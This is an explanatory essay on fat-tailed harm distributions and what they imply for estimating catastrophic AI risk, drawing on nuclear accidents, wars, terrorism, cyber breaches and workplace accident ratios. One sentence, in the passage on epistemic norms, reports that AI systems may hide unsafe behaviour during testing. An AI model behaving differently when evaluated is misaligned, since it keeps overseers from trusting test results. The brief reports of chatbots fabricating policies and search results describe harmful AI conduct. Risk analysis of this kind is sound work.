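# Fat Tails in Harm from AI, and What Near Misses in Other Technologies Show

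## What is a fat tail, and why does it matter for harm from AI?

A distribution of harm has a fat tail when very large events are rare but still common enough to make up much of the total harm. Wars and earthquakes are examples. Falls from ladders are not, because there are a great many of them and no single fall adds much to the year's total. The difference matters whenever people use a record of smaller mishaps to judge the danger of a disaster, and artificial intelligence now has such a record. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, had reached Incident 1618 by the end of July 2026. The *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) compiles automatically from news stories, had about 17,000 entries in mid-September. None of these events killed anywhere near a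 million people. What can we infer from this about the chance that a future event will?

Very little, without also knowing how quickly the probability of an event falls as its size grows.

### Terms

An *incident* is an event in which a system caused harm, or failed in a way that could have caused it, such as when a car slides on ice into a gatepost. A *near miss* is an incident that did little or no harm but could have done serious harm if circumstances had differed slightly, such as when a driver runs a red light and the cross street is empty. A *precursor* is an incident that completes part of a known path to disaster, so that someone can estimate the probability of the rest. For example, if a lorry's main brakes fail on a hill and its emergency brake holds, an engineer who knows how often emergency brakes fail can estimate how likely a crash was.

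*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which events could have occurred, here miles driven, and it is the denominator of any rate. The *severity distribution* is how probable harms of each size are, given that a harmful event occurs. For crashes, it gives the shares that bend a bumper, break a bone or kill someone. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) classifies 96% of one set of self-driving-car incidents as negligible or minor and only three incidents as "substantial".

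A *catastrophe* is an event at the extreme end of the severity scale. On one town's roads, that might be a full coach going off a bridge. For AI, the proposed thresholds vary widely. A severity scale from MIT FutureTech, a research group, starts its top level above one million deaths, which is a convenient threshold for arithmetic. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) requires roughly a tenth of the world's population to be affected. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that insurers start much lower, at losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and keeps the label "societal-scale" for losses above $50 billion. AI may already have had its first catastrophe by the insurers' threshold, since some copyright cases over the training of AI systems run to billions. It has had none by the other two, though the AI Incident Database includes a deadly American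 strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part.

The meaning of "incident" also varies. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* uses the word only for actual harm, and uses "hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to harm. Hazards are a much broader category than near misses. For example, the OECD's monitor filed as a hazard a bank chief executive's warning in September 2026 that AI might lead to job losses, although nothing had nearly gone wrong.

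It helps to keep frequency and severity separate because they can move in opposite directions. Trout and colleagues built one index of incidents and another of AI use. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. Meanwhile, the worst cases became more severe. In 2022, for example, an airline's chatbot invented a refund policy; by 2025 a solar company was suing Google over tens of millions of dollars in contracts that it said it had lost to fabricated AI search results. Trout and colleagues call their data too noisy and too short for strong conclusions, and a few lawsuits are not a good measure of severity. Still, the two trends, taken separately, suggest opposite conclusions about whether AI is becoming safer.

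### Thin and fat tails in numbers

Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* compares human height with town population to show the difference between quantities that have a typical size and quantities that do not. The tallest adult man on record was 272 cm and the shortest 57 cm, a ratio of 4.8. The largest American town has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest.

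The usual benchmark for a thin tail is the exponential distribution. If its mean is 1, the chance of exceeding a size $x$ is $e^{-x}$. The standard fat-tailed distribution is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest event that counts has size 1, then

$$P(X > x) = x^{-\alpha}$$

where alpha, the *tail index*, sets how fast the tail falls. The lower the alpha, the fatter the tail. (Newman writes alpha for a number one larger, the exponent of the probability density, so figures from different papers often need converting.)

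| Chance of exceeding | Exponential, mean 1 | Pareto, alpha 2 | Pareto, alpha 1 | Pareto, alpha 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 3.5 |
| 100 | 1 in 10⁴³ | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 13 |
| 1,000,000 | effectively never | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 1 in 2,000 |

With a Pareto tail, each tenfold increase in an event's size divides its probability by the same factor. That factor grows with each tenfold increase if the tail is exponential, so the probability is soon practically zero.

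The first row slightly overstates the contrast, because its distributions have different means. A Pareto distribution with alpha at 2 has a mean of 2. An exponential distribution with the same mean exceeds 10 about once in 148 events, which is not far from the Pareto's 1 in 100. But the chance of exceeding 100 is 1 in 5 × 10²¹ for the exponential and 1 in 10,000 for the Pareto. So two distributions can give roughly the same probabilities for almost everything that has ever happened, yet vastly different probabilities for disasters.

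A fat tail also makes an extreme total more likely to come from one very large value than from several moderately large ones. If two people have a combined height of 4.1 metres, most likely both are about 2.05 metres tall. But if two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, the most likely split is about $35,999,000 and $1,000, in an example from *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020). Similarly, ruin under a fat tail tends to come from one event rather than a run of bad years. Insurers fear this because, past a certain fatness, each new policy adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium.

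Many distributions have tails fatter than an exponential but thinner than a Pareto. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) graded the severity of errors by 21 language models and treated each model's severity distribution as a property separate from its error rate. For 17 of the models, severity fell off more slowly than an exponential. A pure Pareto tail was not the best fit for any of them. The grading scale had only eight steps above zero, so the result doesn't extend to extreme events, but it is a reason not to assume that a tail fatter than exponential belongs in the right-hand columns of the table.

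### What happens to averages

The mean of a Pareto distribution can be split into contributions from events in different size bands, such as 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and 100 to 1,000. When alpha is 2, the first band contributes 1.8, the second 0.18 and the third 0.018, and the total approaches 2 as more bands are added. When alpha is 1, every band contributes 2.3, so the total grows without limit. When alpha is 0.55, each band contributes nearly three times as much as the band below it. The mean is therefore infinite whenever alpha is 1 or less. The variance, the usual measure of spread, is infinite whenever alpha is 2 or less, and the textbook formulas for the margin of error of an average then no longer apply.

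Any real list of losses has a finite average, as Newman points out, because it is a finite list of finite numbers. But a second list from the same source may have a very different average. The true mean is also finite, because real harm has a ceiling (there are only about eight billion people). But when alpha is below 1, the mean depends mostly on that ceiling, and a record of losses far below the ceiling doesn't show where it is.

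Even when the mean is finite, the average of past losses is an unreliable estimate of it. In the distribution behind the "80/20 rule", with alpha a little above 1, 92% of observations fall below the mean. Taleb calculates that it would take about 10¹¹ observations to estimate this mean as accurately as 30 observations estimate the mean of a bell curve. Past losses usually don't yet include the rare large one, so their average is usually too low.

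Past maxima have the same weakness. In Taleb's example, a town builds its levee to the height of the worst flood on record, forgetting that this flood also exceeded every flood before it. Under any distribution, something will eventually break the record, but how far it goes past the record depends on the tail. With a Pareto tail and an alpha of 1, half of all record-breaking events at least double the old record. With exponential losses of mean 1, the record after a thousand events is around 7, and only about one in 1,100 record-breaking events would at least double it.

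*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) distinguishes alignment research from ordinary AI evaluation, which reports average performance. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, has to bound the worst case using sparse samples from a fat-tailed distribution, and the systems may hide unsafe behaviour during testing.

### From small events to catastrophes

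The Pareto formula gives an *incident-to-catastrophe ratio*, the number of incidents of a stated kind for each catastrophe. Suppose the smallest event that counts is one death and a catastrophe is a million deaths. If one Pareto tail holds over the whole range, the ratio is a million raised to the power alpha, whatever else is true of the small events. That is about 2,000 fatal events per catastrophe when alpha is 0.55, a million when alpha is 1, and a trillion when alpha is 2.

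Suppose that AI had caused 2,000 fatal events and no catastrophe. If alpha were 1, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be 99.8%. If alpha were 0.55, the expected number of catastrophes would be one, about 500 times higher, but the chance of seeing none would still be 37%. The clean record is therefore less than three times as likely under the thinner tail (alpha of 1) as under the fatter one, so thousands of incidents without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the tail is thin.

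The mid-sized events in such a record would be far more useful. Out of 2,000 fatal events, about 160 should kill more than a hundred people if alpha is 0.55, about 20 if alpha is 1, and probably none if alpha is 2. Anyone with the death tolls could tell these cases apart without waiting for a catastrophe. This is harder with the actual AI record, because most entries involve no deaths and severities are often recorded only as rankings. For example, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses 1,498 incidents whose ratings put harms in order but don't set a fixed distance between grades.

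The ratio is also sensitive to alpha. It is about 250,000 at an alpha of 0.9 and about 4 million at 1.1, so an error that would look small in most statistical work changes the answer sixteenfold. Engineers who study power cuts, which also have an approximate Pareto tail, face the same problem. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) acknowledges considerable uncertainty in any extrapolation beyond the largest blackout yet seen, but holds that a rough allowance for the largest blackouts is better than ignoring them. That seems right, provided nobody presents the rough figure as precise.

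To get from the ratio to a yearly risk, one multiplies three things:

$$\text{catastrophes per year} = \text{exposure} \times \text{incidents per unit of exposure} \times R^{-\alpha}$$

Here $R$ is the size of a catastrophe divided by the size of the smallest event that counts. In Trout and colleagues' figures, incidents per unit of use fell about fivefold in two years, but use grew so much that the number of incidents still quadrupled. With alpha fixed, the expected number of catastrophes would have quadrupled too. If use had not grown, a drop in alpha from 1 to about 0.88 would have cancelled the fivefold improvement.

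### Shape and cause

Whether small and large events have the same causes is a separate question from the shape of the tail, though people often confuse the two. The *common-cause hypothesis* is the claim that minor and major accidents have the same causes, so that reducing one reduces the other.

The shape of a distribution of harms cannot show whether preventing small accidents also prevents large ones. Suppose pans of oil flare up fairly often in two towns, and houses rarely burn down. In the first town, house fires are flare-ups that nobody caught in time, so a lid beside every stove prevents both. In the second, house fires start in old wiring, so the lids prevent only flare-ups. The sizes of fires could still follow the same Pareto tail, with the same alpha, in both towns. If each town had 2,000 flare-ups for each house fire and the lids then halved the flare-ups, the ratio would stay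 at 2,000 in the first town and drop to 1,000 in the second. An official in the second town who kept using the old ratio would report that the risk of house fires had halved, when it had not changed.

The two questions give four combinations.

| | Small and large events share causes | Small and large events have separate causes |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tail** | Counting small events helps: past averages are a fair guide, and fewer small events mean fewer large ones. | Counting helps with total harm, most of which comes from small events. It is no guide to the rare large one. |
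| **Fat tail** | Counting helps with the trend in large events. Their absolute level depends on alpha as well. | Counting does not help with large events, which make up much of the harm, and a falling count can give false comfort. |

The entry for a fat tail with shared causes holds only if whatever reduces the small events does not change the severity distribution. A measure that stops only the mildest incidents reduces the number of incidents but prevents no catastrophes, even if all the incidents began in the same way.

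If the tail is fat but large and small events have separate causes, the ratio calculation may fail. The large events can include a *dragon king*, an event far larger than the rest of the distribution predicts, because a different mechanism produced it. Someone could then measure alpha perfectly on ten thousand small events, extend the line to a million deaths, and get a probability that is far too low. A chatbot that misquotes a refund policy and a model that helps somebody make a pathogen might both come from one weakness in how developers control what a model will say, or they might have nothing in common except that both involve AI. To find out, someone has to investigate how each kind of failure happens, because fitting a curve to the sizes of past incidents can't show whether they share a cause.

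## How is a fat tail detected, and which technologies have one?

Curve fitting can show how fast a tail falls if the record contains enough large events, but it can't reveal causes. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) sets out what is now the usual procedure. The analyst chooses a threshold, fits a Pareto tail (also called a power law) to the events above it, and checks whether that curve matches the data and whether another curve matches just as well. Most earlier claims of a power law were made without these checks.

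### Fitting the tail

Few quantities follow a Pareto distribution over their whole range, and most records miss many of the small events, so analysts discard everything below a threshold. Setting it too low lets ordinary events that follow some other curve distort the estimate, and setting it too high leaves few events to fit.

A common method is to estimate the tail at many thresholds and look for a range where the estimate stops changing. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) used this method to select the 118 largest losses from climate disasters, about 5% of its record. Clauset and colleagues object that the method relies too much on visual judgment. They instead try every possible threshold and keep the one where the fitted curve is closest to the data. In their tests, this worked well with about 1,000 events above the threshold, which is more than many disaster records contain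 in total.

Suppose $n$ events exceed a threshold $u$, and their sizes are $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The usual estimate of the tail index is the Hill estimator:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln (x_i/u)}$$

For example, suppose the threshold is $10 million and three losses exceed it, of $20 million, $50 million and $100 million. These are 2, 5 and 10 times the threshold. The natural logarithms of those multiples are 0.69, 1.61 and 2.30, and the estimate of alpha is 3 divided by their sum, or 0.65. The standard error is roughly $\hat{\alpha}/\sqrt{n}$, here 0.38, so the true alpha could easily be 0.3 or 1.2. Clauset and colleagues suggest 50 events as a rough minimum.

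The Hill estimator assumes that the tail is Pareto. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and the like, offers a fit that assumes less. For nearly all the distributions in common use, the amounts by which events exceed a high threshold approximately follow the *generalised Pareto distribution*:

$$P(X - u > y \mid X > u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

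Here $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) sets the shape. If $\xi$ is positive, the tail is fat and alpha is $1/\xi$. If $\xi$ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential. If $\xi$ is negative, there is a largest possible event, at $\sigma/|\xi|$ above the threshold. A single fit can therefore give a fat, thin or capped tail. The climate study estimated $\xi$ at 0.36 for money lost and 0.46 for deaths, which means tail indices of about 2.8 and 2.2. Both tails are fat, but they have finite means.

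### Why a straight line is not enough

When the chance of exceeding each size is plotted with both axes logarithmic, a Pareto distribution appears as a straight line with a slope of minus alpha. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* warns that results "can be grossly erroneous" when they come from seeing a line in the plotted data and measuring its slope.

Distributions other than the Pareto can also look straight on logarithmic axes. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a Pareto distribution, an exponential and a *lognormal*, a distribution in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. All three samples looked roughly straight. The fitted slope can also be badly wrong. When they fitted a line to a histogram of 10,000 values from a Pareto distribution with an alpha of 1.5, the slope implied an alpha of 0.39, with a stated error of only 0.05.

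A high r², the share of variation that the line accounts for, also does little to distinguish a Pareto tail from other distributions. *Workplace Accidents and Self-Organized Criticality* (2018) fitted a power law to American workplace accidents by days of work lost, got an r² of 0.977 and called the fit excellent. That may be right, but a line can account for nearly all the variation even in data that don't follow a power law.

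A better check is to generate a few thousand artificial data sets from the fitted Pareto curve, fit each in the same way, and count how many lie further from their own fitted curves than the real data lie from theirs. Clauset and colleagues reject the Pareto if fewer than one in ten do. Otherwise, they compute how probable the data are under the Pareto and under each rival curve, and test whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

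Clauset and colleagues tested 24 data sets that people had thought might follow power laws. Seven failed outright, including Californian earthquakes, which a Pareto distribution fits only with an extra cut-off at the top. Wars, terrorist attacks and blackouts all passed, but a lognormal fitted them about equally well. The researchers could rule out the lognormal for only one of the 24, the sizes of web downloads.

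The choice matters most beyond the range of the data, because a lognormal tail eventually falls faster than any Pareto.

### How uncertain the answer is

Suppose a record has 50 events above its threshold and the Hill estimate of alpha is exactly 1, with a standard error of about 0.14. The estimated chance that a tail event is at least 10,000 times the threshold is then 1 in 10,000. The chance is 1 in 2,750 if the true alpha is one standard error lower, at 0.86, and 1 in 36,000 if it is one standard error higher, at 1.14. Both differ from the estimate by a factor of about 3.6, and the true chance lies outside that range about one time in three. At two standard errors, the factor is 13. Reducing the one-standard-error factor to 1.5 would take about 500 tail events.

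The largest of 50 such events would typically be about 70 times the threshold. The calculation therefore covers events more than a hundred times larger than any in the record, and it assumes the tail is still Pareto at those sizes.

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) used a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks from 1968 to 2007 to estimate how likely an attack as large as the one on New York on 11 September 2001 had been. They removed that attack, which killed 2,749 people by their count, and estimated the chance of at least one attack of that size from the rest. The next largest, truck bombings in Sinjar in Iraq, had killed about 500. A Pareto tail starting at ten deaths, with alpha at 1.4, gave a 30% chance. Letting the threshold vary as well gave 35%, with a 90% interval from 18% to 67%. A lognormal gave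 11%, and a stretched exponential gave 19%.

No test could distinguish between the three curves, even with roughly a thousand attacks in the tail. The estimated probability varied threefold depending on the curve, for an event only five or six times larger than the next largest. Still, every curve put the chance well above 1%, so Clauset and Woodard could conclude that the size of the attack was not a statistical outlier. Records like this can support a judgment that an extreme event is not absurdly improbable, but not a precise estimate of its probability, and they are even less reliable for events thousands of times larger than any yet seen.

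### What nuclear accidents cost

Nuclear power has a long record that includes a few enormous accidents. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, collected 174 accidents from 1946 to 2014. They counted any unintended event at a nuclear energy facility (including mines and fuel plants) that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. They calculated the cost of each accident by adding up destroyed property, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for every death.

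Nuclear accidents costing more than $20 million became less frequent per reactor from the 1970s onwards, and after Chernobyl in 1986 the rate settled at about one a year worldwide. Soon after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the distribution of costs changed too. The median fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the tail grew much fatter. Before 1980, the probability of larger costs fell off exponentially, while the 59 accidents since then fit a Pareto tail with an alpha of about 0.55. Fukushima, in 2011, accounted for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents.

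Wheatley and colleagues interpret this as a known pattern in engineering, in which better controls suppress moderate accidents but leave extreme ones in place or even worsen them. They also mention that the median may have fallen partly because the industry probably reported more of its small accidents after Three Mile Island.

The estimate of alpha is fairly robust. With 59 events, the standard error is about 0.07, so alpha stays below 1, the range in which the mean is infinite, even with a generous margin of error. The estimate stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 as Wheatley and colleagues raised the threshold from $20 million to $1 billion. Deleting both Chernobyl and Fukushima would raise it only to about 0.63 by the Hill formula. The choice of period matters more, because a single Pareto tail fits the whole record since 1946 badly, while a lognormal fits it well. The case for a pure Pareto therefore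 depends on splitting the record at 1980.

With alpha this low, the average loss depends on the largest possible loss. If no accident can cost more than Fukushima, the mean cost of accidents that exceed $20 million is $1.5 billion. If the worst possible accident costs ten times as much as Fukushima, the mean is $5.4 billion, and if it costs a hundred times as much, the mean is $20 billion. Wheatley and colleagues imagine that the largest loss could be tens of trillions of dollars, if an accident made New York or Zurich uninhabitable.

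### Dragon kings

They also looked for dragon kings, accidents too large to fit even this tail. Sornette and Ouillon (2012), in *Dragon-kings*, attribute such events to amplifying mechanisms that are fully active only in them. One of their examples is a row of blocks joined by springs and dragged across a rough surface. If the springs are soft, the blocks slip in groups of all sizes, and the sizes follow a power law. Stiff springs make all the blocks slip at once far more often than the smaller slips would suggest.

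For reactors, the clearest sign of a fat tail is in the amount of radiation released. Wheatley and colleagues had release figures for 33 accidents, on a scale where each step means ten times more radioactivity. Up to about 5 on the scale, the releases follow a Pareto distribution. Then there is a gap, and four accidents cluster between 7 and 8: Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym, a 1957 disaster in the Soviet Union. A model that treats the largest releases as a separate group fits better than a single curve (p = 0.04). Wheatley and colleagues suggest that past a certain point, a cascade of failures sends a release out of control.

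That is suggestive, but the fit used only 15 accidents, and all the evidence comes from four of them. The evidence from costs is weaker, because a test on the three costliest accidents since 1980 gave p-values around 0.1, and those accidents still lie roughly on the straight line. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) applied a wider set of outlier tests to the same kinds of data and concluded that the largest nuclear accidents are dragon kings. Sornette and Ouillon, who favor the idea, call the field "very delicate and difficult" because the data are scarce.

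The decision greatly affects the estimated loss. Wheatley and colleagues tried adding a still fatter tail, with alpha at 0.4, for accidents above $1.1 billion, based on five accidents. At their highest accident rate, this raised the loss that has a 1% chance of being exceeded in a given year from $116 billion to $332 billion.

### Revisions and objections

The journal version of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) still put alpha between 0.5 and 0.6, but other figures had changed substantially. Chernobyl's estimated cost rose from $32 billion in the preprint to $259 billion, and Three Mile Island's from under $3 billion to $11 billion, according to Hakner (2016), *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say*, a University of Sussex announcement of the results. Chernobyl and Fukushima together now cost nearly five times as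 much as the other 173 accidents combined. Fukushima's share of the damage fell from 60% to about a third, although its estimated cost had not changed. The preprint estimated a 50% chance of another accident on Fukushima's scale within 50 years, and the journal version lengthened that period to 60 to 150 years.

Alpha hardly changed when the estimated cost of Chernobyl rose eightfold because the Hill estimator uses the logarithms of costs. Multiplying one cost by eight adds 2.1 to a sum of about 107, which lowers alpha from 0.55 to 0.54. Shares and totals use the costs themselves, so the "60% of all damage" figure is more sensitive to a change in one estimate.

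An eightfold revision is also a reason to doubt cost as a measure. Cost depends on what the analyst includes and on what governments decide afterwards, such as how many people to evacuate and how thoroughly to clean the soil. Estimates of the eventual cancer deaths from Chernobyl differ by many thousands, and each thousand adds $6 billion. Cost can also be a poor guide to danger. The third-costliest accident on the list, at $15.5 billion, was a 1995 leak of sodium coolant at the Monju reactor in Tsuruga, Japan, which released no radiation to the surroundings and killed nobody. Three Mile Island is next to Chernobyl on the radiation scale but cost a small fraction as much.

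The official alternative, the International Nuclear Event Scale, also has faults. It runs only to 7, and Wheatley and colleagues calculate that Fukushima would need a 10 or 11 for its score to match its cost. They had official scores for only 72 of their 174 accidents. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no list of accidents, so they had to use one compiled by the *Guardian* newspaper and data gathered by Sovacool.

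Much of the apparent agreement between nuclear studies comes from shared data. Hofert and Wüthrich (2013), in *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents*, tested the industry's safety estimates against Sovacool's earlier list and found tail indices between 0.6 and 0.8, which imply an infinite mean loss. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) also found nuclear losses to be in the infinite-mean range, whereas conventional safety analysis implies a finite mean and variance. Both studies used an earlier, 102-accident version of the database that Wheatley and colleagues later enlarged.

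A more recent study widens the base a little. Pazsit and Avdic (2026), in *Search for Scaling Laws in Nuclear and Radiological Events*, used two databases, one of nuclear events from ETH Zurich (where Wheatley and Sornette worked) and one of radiological incidents. In both, the intervals between nuclear events follow an exponential distribution, as they would if events arrived independently at a steady rate. On severity, they conclude that the data "may follow a power law". That "may" is about right. The case for a tail much fatter than an exponential is good, but the case for an exact Pareto with a known alpha is not. (Researchers have also fitted a Pareto distribution to the severity of reactor precursors, which are far more numerous than accidents.)

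### Wars, attacks, breaches and accidents

Interstate war deaths have about as fat a tail as nuclear costs. The meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson argued in the mid-twentieth century that war sizes follow a power law. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, checked this claim with modern methods on 95 wars between 1823 and 2003. The 51 wars with more than 7,061 battle deaths fit a Pareto tail with an alpha of 0.53 ± 0.07. The median war killed about 7,900 soldiers, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million.

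Clauset used the fit to test whether the world has become more peaceful since 1945. From 1940 to 2003, only five wars killed more than about 26,600 soldiers, compared with ten between 1914 and 1939. But when he simulated history with a constant risk of war, most runs contained a lull at least as long and as quiet. The lull would have to last about another century to be statistically distinguishable from luck. At that constant risk, the chance of a war as large as the Second World War is about 43% per century. A clean record is again weak evidence of low risk, even in a field with far better data than AI has.

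Other counts give similar results for wars. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) found tail indices between 0.54 and 0.64 in three databases. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for whole wars, but takes about 1.5 as typical for the individual attacks and clashes within a war, which is close to the figure of 1.4 for terrorist attacks. So the tail depends on what counts as one event, since a war can go on adding battles while a single bomb kills only the people near it.

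An average across all terrorist attacks can also obscure large differences between types of attack. Attacks in which attacker and target came from different countries made up only 12% of Clauset and Woodard's record but had an alpha of 0.93. Based on those attacks alone, the estimated chance of an attack as deadly as that of September 2001 was 48%.

Most published estimates of alpha for cyber losses are below 1. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied breaches that exposed more than about 70,000 people's records and found an alpha of 0.7 ± 0.1, regardless of the organisation's size or type. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (2015) calculates that, with an alpha this low, the largest breach should be about 43% as large as all the others combined. For money lost to cyber incidents, *Infinite-mean models in risk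 management* (2024) reports alphas of 0.6 to 0.7, and *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found values below 1 in most business sectors between 2008 and 2020.

*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found that a lognormal and a Pareto with a ceiling fitted hacking breaches since 2014 equally well, so these data don't settle the shape of the tail either. The ceiling reflects the limited number of accounts that could be stolen, which the study puts in the tens of billions. The record also lacks the events that worry insurers most. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) reports that nobody has published a good estimate of the tail for cyber catastrophes, which it defines as events that hit several organisations and cost at least $1 billion. The paper suggests that smaller multi-victim events come from the same distribution.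 If so, they could be used to estimate the tail for the missing large events, but this assumes that small and large events share causes as well as the shape of their distribution.

Industrial and other accidents are harder to summarise, because studies measure different things. In *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, deaths in 1,062 "miscellaneous accidents" (a category separate from industrial and transport accidents) have an alpha of 0.81. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* collects figures from insurers and banks. Alpha is well below 1 for large commercial property losses at two Lloyd's syndicates, about 0.9 for one French insurer's marine losses, and about 1 for some Belgian fire losses. For operational losses at banks, such as fraud and failed systems, it ranges from 0.7 to 1.2 across eight lines of business. Six of the eight estimates are below 1,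 but only two are clearly below 1 after allowing for sampling error. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) rightly cautions that nobody can be certain that any real data set came from a distribution with an infinite mean.

| Harm | Measure and tail | Tail index | Chance that a tail event exceeds 1,000 times the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars, 1823–2003 | Battle deaths; 51 wars above 7,061 | 0.53 | 1 in 39 |
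| Nuclear accidents since 1980 | Cost; 59 accidents above $20 million | 0.55 | 1 in 45 |
| Data breaches | People exposed; breaches above about 70,000 | 0.7 | 1 in 130 |
| Miscellaneous accidents | Deaths; record of 1,062 accidents | 0.81 | 1 in 270 |
| Terrorist attacks, 1968–2007 | Deaths; roughly 1,000 attacks that killed ten or more | 1.4 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Climate disasters | Deaths; largest events in the record | 2.2 | 1 in 3 million |
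| Climate disasters | Cost; largest 118 losses | 2.8 | 1 in 200 million |

The last column extends each Pareto line, so it leaves out any upper limit and carries all the uncertainty in alpha. A field also has no single true index. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* pools disasters of every kind, including earthquakes and epidemics, and gets an index of about 0.48 for deaths, where the climate study gets 2.2.

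### Capped harm and harm that spreads

A single airliner crash, by contrast, can kill at most the people aboard and those it hits on the ground, and even the largest airliners carry fewer than a thousand people. If the smallest event counted is one death, the tail ends about three powers of ten above it.

Deaths in air crashes can appear to follow a power law even when they have an upper limit. *Heavy-tailed distributions in fatal traffic accidents* (2009) modelled each crash by picking an aircraft from the real fleet and drawing a number of deaths at random, with every number from one to the aircraft's capacity equally likely. No simulated crash could kill more people than the largest aircraft holds, but the deaths still followed an apparent power law much like the real one, because the fleet contains many small aircraft and few large ones. Extending that power law to a million deaths would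 give a positive probability to an impossible event. The Hill estimator cannot reveal this limit, because it always returns a positive alpha. A generalised Pareto fit might, because its $\xi$ can be negative, which indicates an upper limit.

At the other extreme, some harms can keep growing once they have started. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* by calculating the ratio of each year's battle deaths to the previous year's, using data from 1946 to 2008. A tenfold rise was about as likely as a tenfold fall. In each further year of fighting, the death rate had about a 10% chance of at least roughly doubling and a 1% chance of rising tenfold or more. Civil wars and interstate wars looked alike, except that civil wars killing more than about 500 people a year tended to shrink the following year, while large interstate wars did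 not.

They then simulated wars, each with a length, a first-year death toll and a series of yearly ratios drawn at random. Without escalation, the simulated interstate wars never became as large as the largest real ones. Once large wars were as likely to grow as to shrink, the sizes came close to those of the past 200 years. The simulated civil wars, which kept the tendency to shrink, matched real civil wars, fewer of which are very large. A civil war usually draws on one country's population, and rebels can't tax or conscript as a state can, whereas a war between states can pull in allies. The evidence for interstate wars is thinner, with only 97 yearly ratios from 18 wars, and other versions of the model fit about as well. Still, the model offers a concrete explanation for a fat tail, in which each step multiplies the harm and nothing slows the growth as the harm gets larger.

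Cyber losses divide the same way. A loss confined to one company can't much exceed what the company is worth, so *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* argues that the largest losses must involve several victims. Eling's *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* describes one example, the WannaCry ransomware of May 2017, which crippled hospitals, banks and transport companies as it spread across 150 countries. It could spread so widely because so many computers had the same flaw.

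All harm has an upper limit, so it is useful to compare that limit with the harm from an ordinary event. The most harm an airliner crash can do is a few hundred times that of a small fatal crash. For wars and reactor accidents, the limit is so far above the typical case that we can't see it in the historical record. Whether harm from AI has a fat tail depends largely on whether one failure can reach many people or systems before somebody stops it.

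A ceiling on each unit also protects only if the units fail separately. The attack on New York in 2001 used two airliners, and most of its victims were in the buildings they brought down. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* notes that a standard document from the Swiss insurance regulator sets alpha at 1 for some aircraft insurance, the fattest tail among the document's main classes of damage, even though each aircraft has a fixed number of seats.

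## Do frequent minor accidents predict rare disasters at work and in industry?

Safety managers have used small accidents to judge the danger of large ones for nearly a century, so workplaces offer the longest test of whether the two share causes. The practice goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an official at the American insurer Travelers, who estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that out of 330 accidents, 300 would cause no injury, 29 minor injuries and one a major injury. Trainers usually draw these proportions as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

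People read the triangle either as a description of how often accidents of each severity happen or as the common-cause hypothesis, which implies that a factory that cuts its minor accidents should expect fewer deaths. Heinrich believed both, and he stated in his first edition that all 330 accidents had the same cause.

### Heinrich's and Bird's counts

Heinrich's "major injury" category included much milder injuries than the phrase suggests. *Reviewing Heinrich* (Manuele, 2011) quotes the definition, which covers any case reported to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner. Insurers at the time paid for most treatment beyond first aid, so a cut that needed stitches could count. Minor injuries were scratches and bruises. Deaths had no tier of their own, so the ratio didn't show the number of accidents per death, though many people have used it that way. Manuele describes a safety director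 whose company had one death and 30 injuries that kept people off work. The director thought this confirmed Heinrich's figures, but all 31 cases belonged in the top tier by Heinrich's definitions.

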